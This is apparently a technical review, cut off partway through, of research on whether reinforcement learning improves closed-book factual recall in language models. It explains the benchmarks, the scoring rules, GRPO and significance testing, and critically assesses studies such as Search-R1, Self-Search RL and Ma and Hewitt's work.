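# Reinforcement learning and factual recall in language models: gains and costs in closed-book question answering

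## Closed-book question answering, its scoring and reinforcement learning

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict text. During this first stage, called pre-training, it also learns facts, so it can later answer many questions about the world without looking anything up. Developers usually then train it further. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, each answer receives a score, and the training program uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour.

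Reinforcement learning has made models much better at mathematics and programming. It is less clear whether it also makes them better at recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained a model to use reasoning to recall facts it had already learned, and reported gains on several tests. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, reported gains in models that wrote no reasoning at all. A third view is that this training makes models less reliable on facts. Most of the evidence comes from a few public tests and a few scoring rules, and some of the disagreement comes from the details of those tests and rules.

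In closed-book question answering, a language model receives only a question, without the document or search results it would get in an open-book test. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) named the task in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* and compared it to an exam for which a student has to memorize everything beforehand. For example, a model might be asked "In which country was the first permanent bungee jumping site situated?" If it gives the correct answer, "New Zealand", either the fact was in its weights or it made a good guess. Facts stored in the weights, also called parameters, are the model's parametric knowledge, and producing one of them is factual recall.

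Larger models store more facts. Roberts and colleagues tested one family of models on trivia questions and saw accuracy rise from 23.8% at 220 million parameters to 42.3% at 11 billion. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports the same trend in a family of small models called nanochat, and higher accuracy on questions whose answers the pre-training text supports. But a closed-book score is an imperfect measure of what a model stores, because models store some facts that they fail to produce when asked.

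### The test sets

TriviaQA is the oldest test in common use. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built it from 95,956 question-answer pairs on 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They meant it as a reading test and attached documents to every question, but closed-book researchers discard the documents. *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (2022) lists the usual closed-book split as 78,785 questions for training, 8,837 for development and 11,313 for testing. Among 100 answers that had been marked wrong, Joshi and colleagues found three where the answer key was mistaken and three that were valid but missing from the key.

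*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) used real queries to Google's search engine, and annotators marked the answer, if there was one, on a Wikipedia page. The full release has 307,373 training examples. Closed-book work uses a smaller version, described in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019), which keeps only questions with a short answer of at most five tokens (words or parts of words). Its test set has 3,610 questions.

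Automatic scoring against the Natural Questions answer key marks some right answers wrong. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers marked wrong this way and found that only 62% actually were. Some of the others were right answers phrased differently from the key. For the question of where the US launches space shuttles from, the key lists only "florida", so a model that names the Kennedy launch pad gets no credit. Other questions, such as who is secretary of state for Northern Ireland, have answers that depend on the date. After correcting for these problems, the team estimated its model's accuracy at 57.8%, compared with about 35% for its best models under automatic scoring.

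PopQA covers obscure subjects as well as famous ones. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) generated its roughly 14,000 questions by fitting facts from Wikidata, a public database, into templates for 16 kinds of relation. They used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. For some relations, the answers are easy to guess. A person's name often reveals their nationality, and "red" is a reasonable guess for any question about a colour.

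*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a multi-hop test, meaning that each question should require at least two facts. To answer "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", for example, one must first identify Thom Yorke and then know his birth date. Crowd workers wrote the 112,779 questions while looking at pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, but not all of the questions need two steps. The team set aside 18,089 mostly one-step questions for training, and even in the harder development set, about 8% did not need two steps.

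StrategyQA questions don't state the steps needed to answer them. For example, answering "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" requires comparing two dates that the question doesn't mention. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) assembled 2,780 such yes-or-no questions in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, and experts who reviewed 100 of them agreed with the given answer in 94 cases. The yes-or-no format is a weakness because a program that always gives the more common answer scores 53.9% on the test portion. A model's score of 70% is therefore much less impressive than it looks.

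SimpleQA is the hardest of the group for small models. Human trainers wrote its 4,326 questions for OpenAI, as described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). A question was included only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong and a second trainer independently reached the same answer as the first. The three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in Yang, Zang and colleagues' main experiments scored between 3.6% and 5.4% on SimpleQA before training.

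OpenAI's team estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found further problems, including wrong reference answers and 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They built SimpleQA Verified, a corrected subset of 1,000 questions, by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and checking conflicting sources. But when choosing between similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all got wrong, so scores on the subset reflect this selection for difficulty as well as the corrections.

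### Scoring an answer

Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer after normalization. The scoring program normalizes both texts by lowercasing them and removing articles, punctuation and extra spaces, so "The Guns of Navarone." and "guns of navarone" count as the same.

The recall score is the share of a model's answers that contain a reference answer. Mallen and colleagues score PopQA this way. Answers in full sentences can still get credit, but a model can easily inflate its score by listing guesses, since a list of ten countries will often include the right one.

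Ma and Hewitt therefore use a third measure, Extracted-Recall, or Ex-Recall. A second language model first reads the answer and, if there are several candidates, keeps only the one stated most confidently. This model is instructed not to correct mistakes. The scoring program then computes the recall score on what remains.

The fourth option is an LLM judge, a language model that sees the question, the reference and the answer and decides whether the two answers mean the same. Here are four possible answers to the bungee question, with 1 for credit and 0 for none:

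| Answer | EM | Recall score | Ex-Recall | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The first permanent site opened in New Zealand, near Queenstown. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Possibly New Zealand, but more likely Australia. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| NZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two answers show equal knowledge, and exact match treats them as opposites. The third settles on the wrong country and still earns a point under the recall score. In the last row only the judge recognizes the abbreviation. (This assumes that "New Zealand" is the sole reference. TriviaQA also accepts the alternative names that Wikipedia lists, so "NZ" might pass there.)

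Before any extra training, GPT-OSS-20B, the model Ma and Hewitt studied, scored 6.0% on Natural Questions by exact match but 30.7% by Ex-Recall. The two measures can also move in opposite directions.

The scores in the judge column depend on the judge's accuracy. Yang, Zang and colleagues compared their judge, a 72-billion-parameter open model, with human graders on 200 answers. Its grades matched the human grades 92% of the time, and every error was the rejection of an answer that the humans accepted. This is reassuring, but the sample was small and contained only short answers, which are easier to grade than long ones. Haas and colleagues had SimpleQA's judge grade the same answers ten times and examined where its grades varied. These cases included answers with extra information, approximate numbers, and polite evasions that could count as either a wrong answer or no answer.

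SimpleQA's judge has to draw that last distinction because it awards three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. The third covers abstention, where the model declines to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Wei and colleagues compute two percentages from these grades. One is the share of all questions that the model got right, and the other is the share it got right among those it attempted. Their harmonic mean is the F-score:

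F = 2 × (correct overall) × (correct when attempted) / (correct overall + correct when attempted)

In the 2024 results, GPT-4o attempted nearly every question, answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and had an F-score of 38.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 28.9% correctly but declined 35% of the questions, and its F-score of 35.0 was close to GPT-4o's. Accuracy alone does not reflect this difference in behaviour, because refusals and false answers both count as zero.

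All of these measures look at one answer per question. A language model, however, assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the program always takes the likeliest one (greedy decoding), the model gives the same answer each time. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), the answers vary. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SSRL*, estimate it by drawing a larger number of samples, K, and counting the correct ones, C. For a single question,

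pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k samples from the K − C wrong ones) / (ways to choose k samples from all K)

The fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen samples include no correct answer. If two of eight samples are correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. A test's score is the average over its questions.

Pass@k can rise substantially as more samples are drawn. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 81.2% on TriviaQA with 1,024 samples, close to a 70-billion-parameter model's 81.4%. But a user who gets 1,024 answers does not know which one to believe, and on a yes/no test like StrategyQA, random guessing would score nearly 100% within a few samples. Pass@k is therefore mostly useful for finding out which questions a model can answer correctly at all. A related measure, accessibility, is how often the correct answer appears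 among many samples drawn before training. Yang, Zang and colleagues draw 128.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training in which the model samples answers and earns a reward when a check finds them correct. For factual questions one round goes roughly like this:

1. The training program takes a question with a known answer, say from the training part of TriviaQA.
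2. The model samples a group of answers to it. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, the text that comes before its final answer, for each one.
3. A check compares each final answer with the reference and assigns a reward. Nothing grades the trace.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that the better answers in the group, traces included, become more probable and the worse ones less so.
5. The adjusted model moves on to new questions.

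The check can be any of the scoring rules above. Yang, Zang and colleagues give 1 if an LLM judge accepts the answer and 0 if not. Ma and Hewitt give 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for an answer that contains the reference along with other text, and 0 for anything else. They subtract 0.1 if the answer isn't in the required format. Their run lasted 1,240 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight answers per question, or more than 300,000 sampled answers in total.

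Step 4 needs a definition of "better". Both teams use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant, which scores each sampled answer against the average of its group. For a group of K answers with rewards r₁ to r_K, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K

Training makes an answer's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero. Suppose the model samples eight answers to the bungee question and two of them say New Zealand. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each wrong one has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +0.875, so training reinforces a rare correct answer more strongly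 than a common one.

If all eight answers are wrong, the average is 0, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens when all eight are right. If the model gets a question right once in 25 tries, all eight answers will be wrong about 72% of the time, which is why a test as hard as SimpleQA makes poor training material for a small model.

Ma and Hewitt use the formula unchanged. Yang, Zang and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which turns +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.73 and −0.58. This changes how much each question counts in training, but not which answers training makes more likely. Both teams add a small penalty for moving too far from the original model.

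The half-point reward can push the model away from correct answers. If all eight answers name New Zealand, two in exactly the reference form and six inside a sentence, the average reward is 0.625. The two short answers then have an advantage of +0.375 and the six sentences −0.125, so training makes the sentences less likely even though they are correct.

Researchers compare RLVR with simpler methods to find out which part of it matters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given answers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is SFT on the correct answers among those sampled from the model itself. Training is on-policy when the samples come from the current version of the model. RFT can be on-policy or off-policy. Ma and Hewitt collected their samples once, from the initial model, while Yang, Zang and colleagues drew new ones in every round. Both discarded the wrong answers,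 whereas GRPO trains the model to make them less likely.

### McNemar's test

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right before training and 630 after. A gain of three points could be luck, since another set of 1,000 questions would have given somewhat different numbers. McNemar's test, which Ma and Hewitt use throughout, compares two models on the same questions by counting those on which they differ. An invented example:

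| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right before training | 550 | 50 |
| Wrong before training | 80 | 320 |

The 550 questions that both versions got right and the 320 that both got wrong carry no information about which version is better, so the test ignores them. That leaves 130. If training had made no real difference, these should split about evenly, 65 each way, and they split 80 to 50. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the sum:

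(80 − 50)² / (80 + 50) = 900 / 130 ≈ 6.9

When there is no real difference, a value above 3.84 occurs only about one time in twenty. Researchers call values above this threshold significant at the 95% level, so 6.9 is significant.

The same three-point gain can also be statistically insignificant. If the model had gained 180 correct answers and lost 150, its accuracy would still have risen from 60% to 63%, but the statistic would be 900/330, or about 2.7. When that many answers change in both directions, a net gain of 30 could plausibly be due to chance.

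McNemar's test accounts only for chance in which questions were included in the test set. Training is also random, so a second run with different samples might end a point higher or lower, and a single run cannot show this variation. A significant result also does not show where the gain came from. Under exact match, the 80 new successes could be facts that the model could not produce before, or answers it was already giving and now gives in fewer words.

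## The view that training on reasoning improves factual recall

On one view, reasoning can help a language model recall a fact, much as people often remember a name by first thinking of things connected with it. A reasoning trace that mentions related facts makes the right answer more probable, and reinforcement learning makes such traces more common. Nobody has to specify what a good trace looks like, because the reward depends only on the final answer.

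### Reasoning without search in Search-R1

The first results supporting this view were a by-product of a study on search engine use. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models to query a search engine while they reasoned. To see how much the search engine contributed, they also trained copies of the same models to reason and answer without it. They called these controls "R1", after DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model whose training method they borrowed.

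The models came from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family. The training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the reward was exact match. TriviaQA and PopQA were not in the training data, so they show whether an improvement carries over to questions from other sources. These are the EM scores of the 7-billion-parameter model, in per cent:

| | Natural Questions (in training data) | HotpotQA (in training data) | TriviaQA | PopQA |
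|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no training | 13.4 | 18.3 | 40.8 | 14.0 |
| Reasoning prompt, no training | 4.8 | 9.2 | 18.5 | 5.4 |
| SFT | 31.8 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 12.1 |
| RL with reasoning, no search | 27.0 | 23.7 | 53.7 | 19.9 |

The control model beat direct answering on all four tests, and it gained almost as much on TriviaQA (12.9 points) as on Natural Questions (13.6).

SFT gave the best score on Natural Questions, 4.8 points ahead of RL, but the gain did not carry over to TriviaQA and PopQA, where the fine-tuned model did worse than the model with neither kind of training. Results at other sizes were similar. On TriviaQA, RL raised the 3-billion-parameter model from 28.8% to 44.9% and the 14-billion-parameter model from 53.1% to 62.8%. SFT barely changed the smaller model's score, at 29.2%, and lowered the larger model's to 46.7%.

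Exact match also rewards a model for answering in the expected few words, so part of the RL gain may be a change of wording. Wording is unlikely to explain all of the TriviaQA result, however, because SFT teaches short answers too and it lowered the TriviaQA score. (SFT may also have done some damage that hid a benefit from shorter answers.)

The baseline is a bigger problem. The first row has neither reasoning nor training and the last row has both, so the difference can't all be due to training. The natural comparison would be the untrained model with a reasoning prompt, but those scores are implausibly low. At 3 billion parameters, asking for reasoning cut the TriviaQA score from 28.8% to 3.2%. A new prompt wouldn't erase that much knowledge, so the scoring program probably failed to find a matching answer in what the model wrote.

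In *ReSeek*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) reprinted the control's scores and added their own test, FictionalHot. They had GPT-5 rewrite ordinary test questions around invented people and things (Taylor Swift became "Lila Starling") and make up new answers, which no model can have stored. The 7-billion-parameter control scored 0.3%, compared with 0.1% for direct answering. If the control had gained on the real tests by guessing from a question's form, it should have kept some of that gain on FictionalHot.

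One table by Li and colleagues lists the Search-R1 training data as Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which would make the TriviaQA gain much less interesting. This appears to be a mistake, because Jin and colleagues describe a mix of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and Li and colleagues used the same mix when they followed the setup.

Reasoning from memory can also go wrong at the first step. Jin and colleagues asked the control model for the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume named Curious. The model wrote that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston", which is where Beyoncé was born. But the perfume is Britney Spears's, so the correct answer is McComb, Mississippi.

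### Models that write their own search results

Fan and colleagues took the idea further in August 2025 with Self-Search RL. The model writes a search query, writes the search results itself from memory, and reasons over them before answering, all in one continuous piece of text. For example, when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, a trained model wrote a query about the prize, wrote three short results naming Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, and answered with his name. For another question, it wrote results that cited Wikipedia and IMDb, though it had access to neither.

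A correct answer earns a reward of 1 in the required format and 0.9 in the wrong format. A wrong answer earns 0.1 if the format is right and 0 otherwise. The training questions again came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Training updated the weights using only the text around the self-written search results, which gave better scores than using all the text.

Fan and colleagues worked mainly with Meta's Llama models and trained their own controls to reason in the ordinary way. The last column below averages six tests, three of which are further multi-hop sets. All scores are EM, in per cent, for the instruction-tuned versions:

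| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama, 3 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Reasoning prompt, no training | 26.2 | 44.4 | 16.0 | 20.7 |
| RL with ordinary reasoning | 35.0 | 52.2 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| Self-Search RL | 43.8 | 58.4 | 25.0 | 35.2 |
| **Llama, 8 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Reasoning prompt, no training | 23.0 | 46.6 | 18.8 | 25.0 |
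| RL with ordinary reasoning | 39.2 | 59.8 | 30.4 | 38.6 |
| Self-Search RL | 48.0 | 62.6 | 34.4 | 43.1 |

These results come closer to isolating the effect of training than the Search-R1 results do, because the untrained models here also reason before answering and still get believable scores. Ordinary RL raised TriviaQA scores by 7.8 points for the smaller model and 13.2 for the larger one, although TriviaQA was again absent from the training data. Before training, the larger model scored higher on TriviaQA without a reasoning prompt (52.8%), and its gain over that score was 7.0 points.

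The advantage of self-written search results over ordinary reasoning is less certain. Nearly all the scores on the larger tests are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each test had only 500 questions, few enough for chance to move a score by about four points either way. The lead on Natural Questions, 8.8 points for both models, is well beyond that margin, but the 8-billion-parameter model's lead of 2.8 points on TriviaQA could be due to chance.

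That model, which averaged 43.1%, also outperformed a Llama model that was trained with the Search-R1 method and could use Google during the test, which averaged 37.1%. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, the model with Google did better, averaging 35.9% to Self-Search's 30.2%, so these results don't show that memory generally beats search.

In a further experiment, a frozen copy of the original model wrote the search results while the model in training wrote the rest. Rewards stalled or collapsed after about 100 steps, and the 8-billion-parameter model ended with an average of 22.4%. Fan and colleagues present this as evidence that the model must supply its own information. But the same model scored 25.0% before training, so the experiment may just have been a failed training run.

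They also tried training without an answer key. The model answered each question 32 times, and the program treated the most common answer as correct. The 3-billion-parameter Llama averaged 56.1% after this training, compared with 35.2% after training with a key. Since nobody supplied the right answers, the gain must have come from the model's own samples. However, the model trained on the test questions, for up to 80 passes. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by only 1.7 points over ordinary Self-Search RL, and it is unclear why the smaller model benefited so much more.

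The clearest failure was on SimpleQA, where the four models trained with Self-Search RL scored between 2.7% and 7.0% on 200 questions. Fan and colleagues concluded that relying on internal knowledge did not help on this benchmark, and suggested that the facts may be too hard for models of this size to retrieve.

Longer reasoning does not always improve recall, either. Before any training, Fan and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, giving both modes the same total number of tokens. Thinking brought no advantage, and neither did adding "Wait, wait, wait" after an answer to make the model reconsider. *Thinking to Recall* (2026), by contrast, reports that reasoning raised pass@k for every model and dataset it covers, with larger benefits for less capable models. The two findings are compatible because pass@k limits the number of samples but not their length. One reasoned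 answer can be more reliable than one direct answer and still use as many tokens as several direct attempts.

### The "think step-by-step" cue

The models in these experiments started out as general-purpose models. Ma and Hewitt studied models that developers had already trained to reason, largely on mathematics and programming. They wanted to know whether such models also reason as well as they can when recalling facts. If so, adding "think step-by-step" to a question should not improve their answers.

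They tried the cue on three models with public weights, ranging from 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, and on OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2. The table gives each score without the cue and then with it. The scores are Ex-Recall for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and plain accuracy for MATH, a set of competition problems. An asterisk marks a change significant at the 95% level by McNemar's test.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
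|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.1 → 61.2* | 30.7 → 32.0 | 80.9 → 80.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 55.1 → 56.1* | 28.0 → 28.7 | 85.8 → 84.8* |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.7 → 12.8 | 7.4 → 7.6 | 64.9 → 64.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.8 → 91.5* | 57.0 → 58.1* | 90.4 → 91.6* |

All eight recall scores went up, by an average of 0.8 points. Four of the gains are statistically significant, namely those on TriviaQA for every model except the smallest and the one on Natural Questions for GPT-5.2. GPT-OSS-20B gained more on Natural Questions (1.3 points) than on TriviaQA (1.1), but only its TriviaQA gain is significant. The usual TriviaQA test set is about three times as large as the one for Natural Questions, which makes small differences easier to detect.

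Ma and Hewitt report that the cue improved recall but not mathematics, and suggest that training on mathematics had already taught the models to reason well there. But GPT-5.2 gained 1.2 points on MATH, a significant gain and larger than either of its recall gains. The other three models lost between 0.5 and 1.0 points, and only Olmo's loss is significant. The experiment therefore shows that these models had a little room to improve on recall, but it is weak evidence that they had more room there than in mathematics.

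Removing reasoning had a much larger effect than encouraging it. When Ma and Hewitt forced the three open models to answer with an empty reasoning trace, recall fell by an average of 6.9 points. GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 60.1% to 45.2% on TriviaQA, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost less than a point on each test. This is good evidence that the two larger models use the trace to recall facts. The drop may overstate the benefit somewhat, since these models had learned to answer after a trace and an empty one is unfamiliar.

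### Training GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA

Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about facts directly, using 80% of the TriviaQA training questions and keeping the other 20% for validation. An answer earned full credit if it matched the reference exactly and half credit if it only contained the reference, with a small deduction for a wrong format.

Ma and Hewitt did not update the whole network. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and learns a small correction to it:

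W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. In this case the narrow side was 32, so the correction had far fewer trainable parameters than W. The run covered about 40,000 questions, with eight sampled answers to each. The training split is larger than that, so the model would have trained on few questions twice.

Ma and Hewitt then tested the model, without the step-by-step cue, on TriviaQA and four sets that it had not trained on. Asterisks mark significant improvements of the RL model over the original, again at the 95% level. The paper does not mark significance for Reasoning-SFT, its name for rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

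| Test | Measure | Original | Reasoning-SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | EM | 36.5 | 38.8 | 63.6* |
| TriviaQA | Ex-Recall | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0* |
| Natural Questions | EM | 6.0 | 6.1 | 18.2* |
| Natural Questions | Ex-Recall | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9* |
| HotpotQA | EM | 7.5 | 7.3 | 17.0* |
| HotpotQA | Ex-Recall | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6* |
| SimpleQA | EM | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.3* |
| SimpleQA | Ex-Recall | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
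| StrategyQA | EM | 71.5 | 72.5 | 74.5* |

The model's exact-match score rose by 27.1 points on TriviaQA and 12.2 on Natural Questions. Much of this may reflect shorter answers, since Ex-Recall, which is less sensitive to wording, rose by only 9.9 and 4.2 points. The Ex-Recall gain on TriviaQA is still large, because the original model failed on about 40% of the questions and training reduced those failures by a quarter.

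The benefit is much smaller on other tests. Training removed about 6% of the failures on Natural Questions and about 3% on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA, Ex-Recall rose by 0.6 points, or roughly 26 of the 4,326 questions. This change is not significant, but the paper's abstract lists it beside the other gains without saying so. The score on StrategyQA rose by 3.0 points, which is significant, but its questions have yes-or-no answers and test inference as well as recall.

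This transfer effect is smaller than the one in Search-R1, where a model that had never trained on TriviaQA gained 12.9 points on it. The two figures are not directly comparable. Jin and colleagues started from a model that answered without reasoning and scored it by exact match. GPT-OSS-20B already reasoned before training, so Ma and Hewitt measured only what further training added.

They also ran two baselines to check whether simpler training would do as well. For Reasoning-SFT, they sampled 40,000 traces that had led the original model to a correct answer and trained the model to imitate them for eight passes. This raised Ex-Recall on TriviaQA by 3.7 points over the original model, compared with 9.9 for RL. On Natural Questions, the gains were 0.8 and 4.2 points, respectively. On SimpleQA, there was practically no difference between the two methods.

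In *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have*, Columbia University's plain-language summary of the work, Ma and Hewitt attribute RL's advantage to learning from fresh samples as the model changes. That is plausible, but the two methods also differed in other ways. RL used more than 300,000 sampled answers, including wrong ones, and its reward favoured short answers. Reasoning-SFT used 40,000 correct traces and apparently counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, which would explain why its exact-match scores barely moved.

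The other baseline was plain SFT, which dropped the reasoning. The model learned to produce the TriviaQA answer after a fixed filler phrase such as "Need answer". Ma and Hewitt tried three settings, and the best had a recall score of 26.3% on TriviaQA. The original model had scored 60.1% with reasoning and 45.2% with an empty trace. (The first figure is a plain recall score and the others are Ex-Recall, but the fine-tuned model gave only one answer at a time, so the two measures should nearly agree.)

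Plain SFT therefore made the model much worse at the test it was trained for. This fits the Search-R1 results, where SFT also lowered TriviaQA scores, though TriviaQA was not in the training data there. The drop does not prove that the missing reasoning was to blame, because a result 19 points below the untrained model's direct answers suggests that the training itself did some damage. A better-tuned version might have been a stronger baseline.

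Ma and Hewitt use spreading activation, a theory of human memory that Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus published in 1975, to explain why reasoning might help. In this theory, memory is a network of linked concepts, and activating one concept partly activates its neighbours. Someone trying to remember the capital of Australia might think of Sydney and Melbourne, then of cities built to be capitals, and so arrive at Canberra. Each word a language model writes affects the probabilities of the words that follow, so mentioning cities built to be capitals could make "Canberra" more likely, even though the model doesn't literally have such a network.

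The experiment does not confirm this explanation. Ma and Hewitt call the theory a loose inspiration, and they did not find that the traces became consistently better in any way a reader could recognize. In their view, the right reasoning for recall is whatever brings out the fact, even if it does not look like an argument. This is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any trace before a correct answer would fit it.

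They also write that all earlier reinforcement learning on question answering gave models access to outside information. They cite Search-R1 as an example but overlook its control models, which were trained for closed-book recall almost a year earlier. Self-Search RL is another earlier exception. The new contribution in 2026 was more careful measurement, using a model that could already reason, a score less sensitive to wording, and significance tests.

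### Reasoning as a route to stored facts

If reasoning helps a model reach facts it has already stored, then models without reasoning training should have stored more facts than they give in direct answers. To test this, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, compared eight pairs of public models, each with an ordinary instruction-following version and a reasoning version.

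Medical billing codes show most clearly how reasoning might help recall. An ordinary model tends to answer at once, and wrongly, when asked what code 57.95 means. A reasoning model first recalls the chapter of the code book, then the range from 57.0 to 57.99, and then the procedure, which is the replacement of a urinary catheter. On a multiple-choice test of such codes, DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, scored 77.8%. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to work through the hierarchy before answering, the gap fell from 23.7 points to 7.5, so the ordinary model evidently already had most of the knowledge it had seemed to lack.

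PopQA has no such hierarchy, but the pattern was similar. When the prompt asked only for an answer, the reasoning version led by 3 to 13 points in seven of the eight pairs and was practically equal in the other. When the prompt told the models to first recall related people and things, the lead fell from 13.4 to 6.5 points for Qwen2.5-32B and from 8.3 to zero for DeepSeek-V3. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, these comparisons cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the difference, because the two versions of a model may differ in several stages of training.

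They therefore also ran a controlled experiment. They used a search tool for large text collections to estimate how often the subject and answer of each PopQA question appear together in pre-training text. For training, they chose questions whose subject and answer never appeared together and which the model had failed to answer in three attempts. For testing, they chose questions whose subject and answer often appeared together but which the model had also failed three times. The model had probably seen these facts often but could not produce them. The two sets covered different kinds of relation, so the training questions could not give away the test answers.

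The test set was built so that the models scored 0% on it before this training. After reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 answered 10.1% of the questions correctly, and the 30-billion-parameter version answered 7.05%. After supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions, the scores were 0.96% and 0.64%, respectively.

A model that fails three times may succeed by luck on the fourth, so some improvement from zero would be expected even without training. But the SFT models had the same chance and stayed below 1%. The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can help a model recall facts that it has stored but fails to produce, although about nine in ten of the test facts were still not recalled.

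*From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that trains the recall step separately. The model receives a question and up to ten retrieved facts, excluding any that contain the answer. In the first stage, it writes additional facts that might connect the question to its answer, and a frozen model uses them to answer. The model being trained earns a reward based on how well that answer matches the reference, so it learns to write useful facts. In the second stage, it learns to reason and answer by itself. Because the model is given retrieved facts, this is not strictly closed-book question answering.

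After training on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B improved on three tests it had not trained on. Compared with the untrained model using a reasoning prompt, its score rose from 28.3% to 33.2% on Natural Questions, from 51.2% to 59.5% on TriviaQA and from 17.8% to 21.2% on PopQA. A language model graded the added facts and judged that more than 80% supplied information that could not be derived from the hints.

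Ying and colleagues also trained the same model with ordinary GRPO and reasoning, without the first stage. This setup is close to the Search-R1 control, but it raised the TriviaQA score by only 1.3 points and slightly lowered the Natural Questions score. Their untrained model had hints and started from much higher scores than the one in Search-R1, so it may have had less to gain from learning how to present an answer. Still, rewarding correct answers after reasoning does not always produce a large gain on new questions.

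## The view that recall improves without written reasoning

In *Beyond Reasoning* (May 2026), Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to answer without written reasoning, and still saw gains of about 10 points. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not help recall only by making useful reasoning traces more common. The paper's explanation is that models often give the correct answer in some attempts, but not as their first choice. Rewarding that answer whenever it appears makes it more probable, even without reasoning.

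### Training on short answers

The prompt calls for a single entity, stated as concisely as possible, and ends with "Answer:", so the model should start with its answer. The reward is 1 if the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't penalize longer text, so only the prompt keeps the model from writing out its reasoning.

Yang and colleagues used three open instruction-following models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, none of which had learned to write long reasoning traces. They started four separate training runs from each model, one per test, using 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, 10,000 from Natural Questions, 5,000 from PopQA and 2,000 from SimpleQA. GRPO sampled five answers per question in each of eight passes through the questions, or 400,000 answers in total for each of the two larger sets. All runs used the same settings.

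The team removed test questions that asked for a fact in the training data, which left 10,802 questions for TriviaQA, 3,300 for Natural Questions, 8,689 for PopQA and 2,192 for SimpleQA. The models answered by greedy decoding, and the same judge graded the answers.

One of the three baselines, SFT, trained the model to imitate the reference answers. Another, RFT, sampled five answers per question from the current model, picked one correct answer at random and trained on it, repeating this for up to 15 rounds.

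The third baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one good and one bad. For a question q with good answer g and bad answer b, the loss that training tries to reduce is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(g|q) / π₀(g|q)) − log(π(b|q) / π₀(b|q)) ] )

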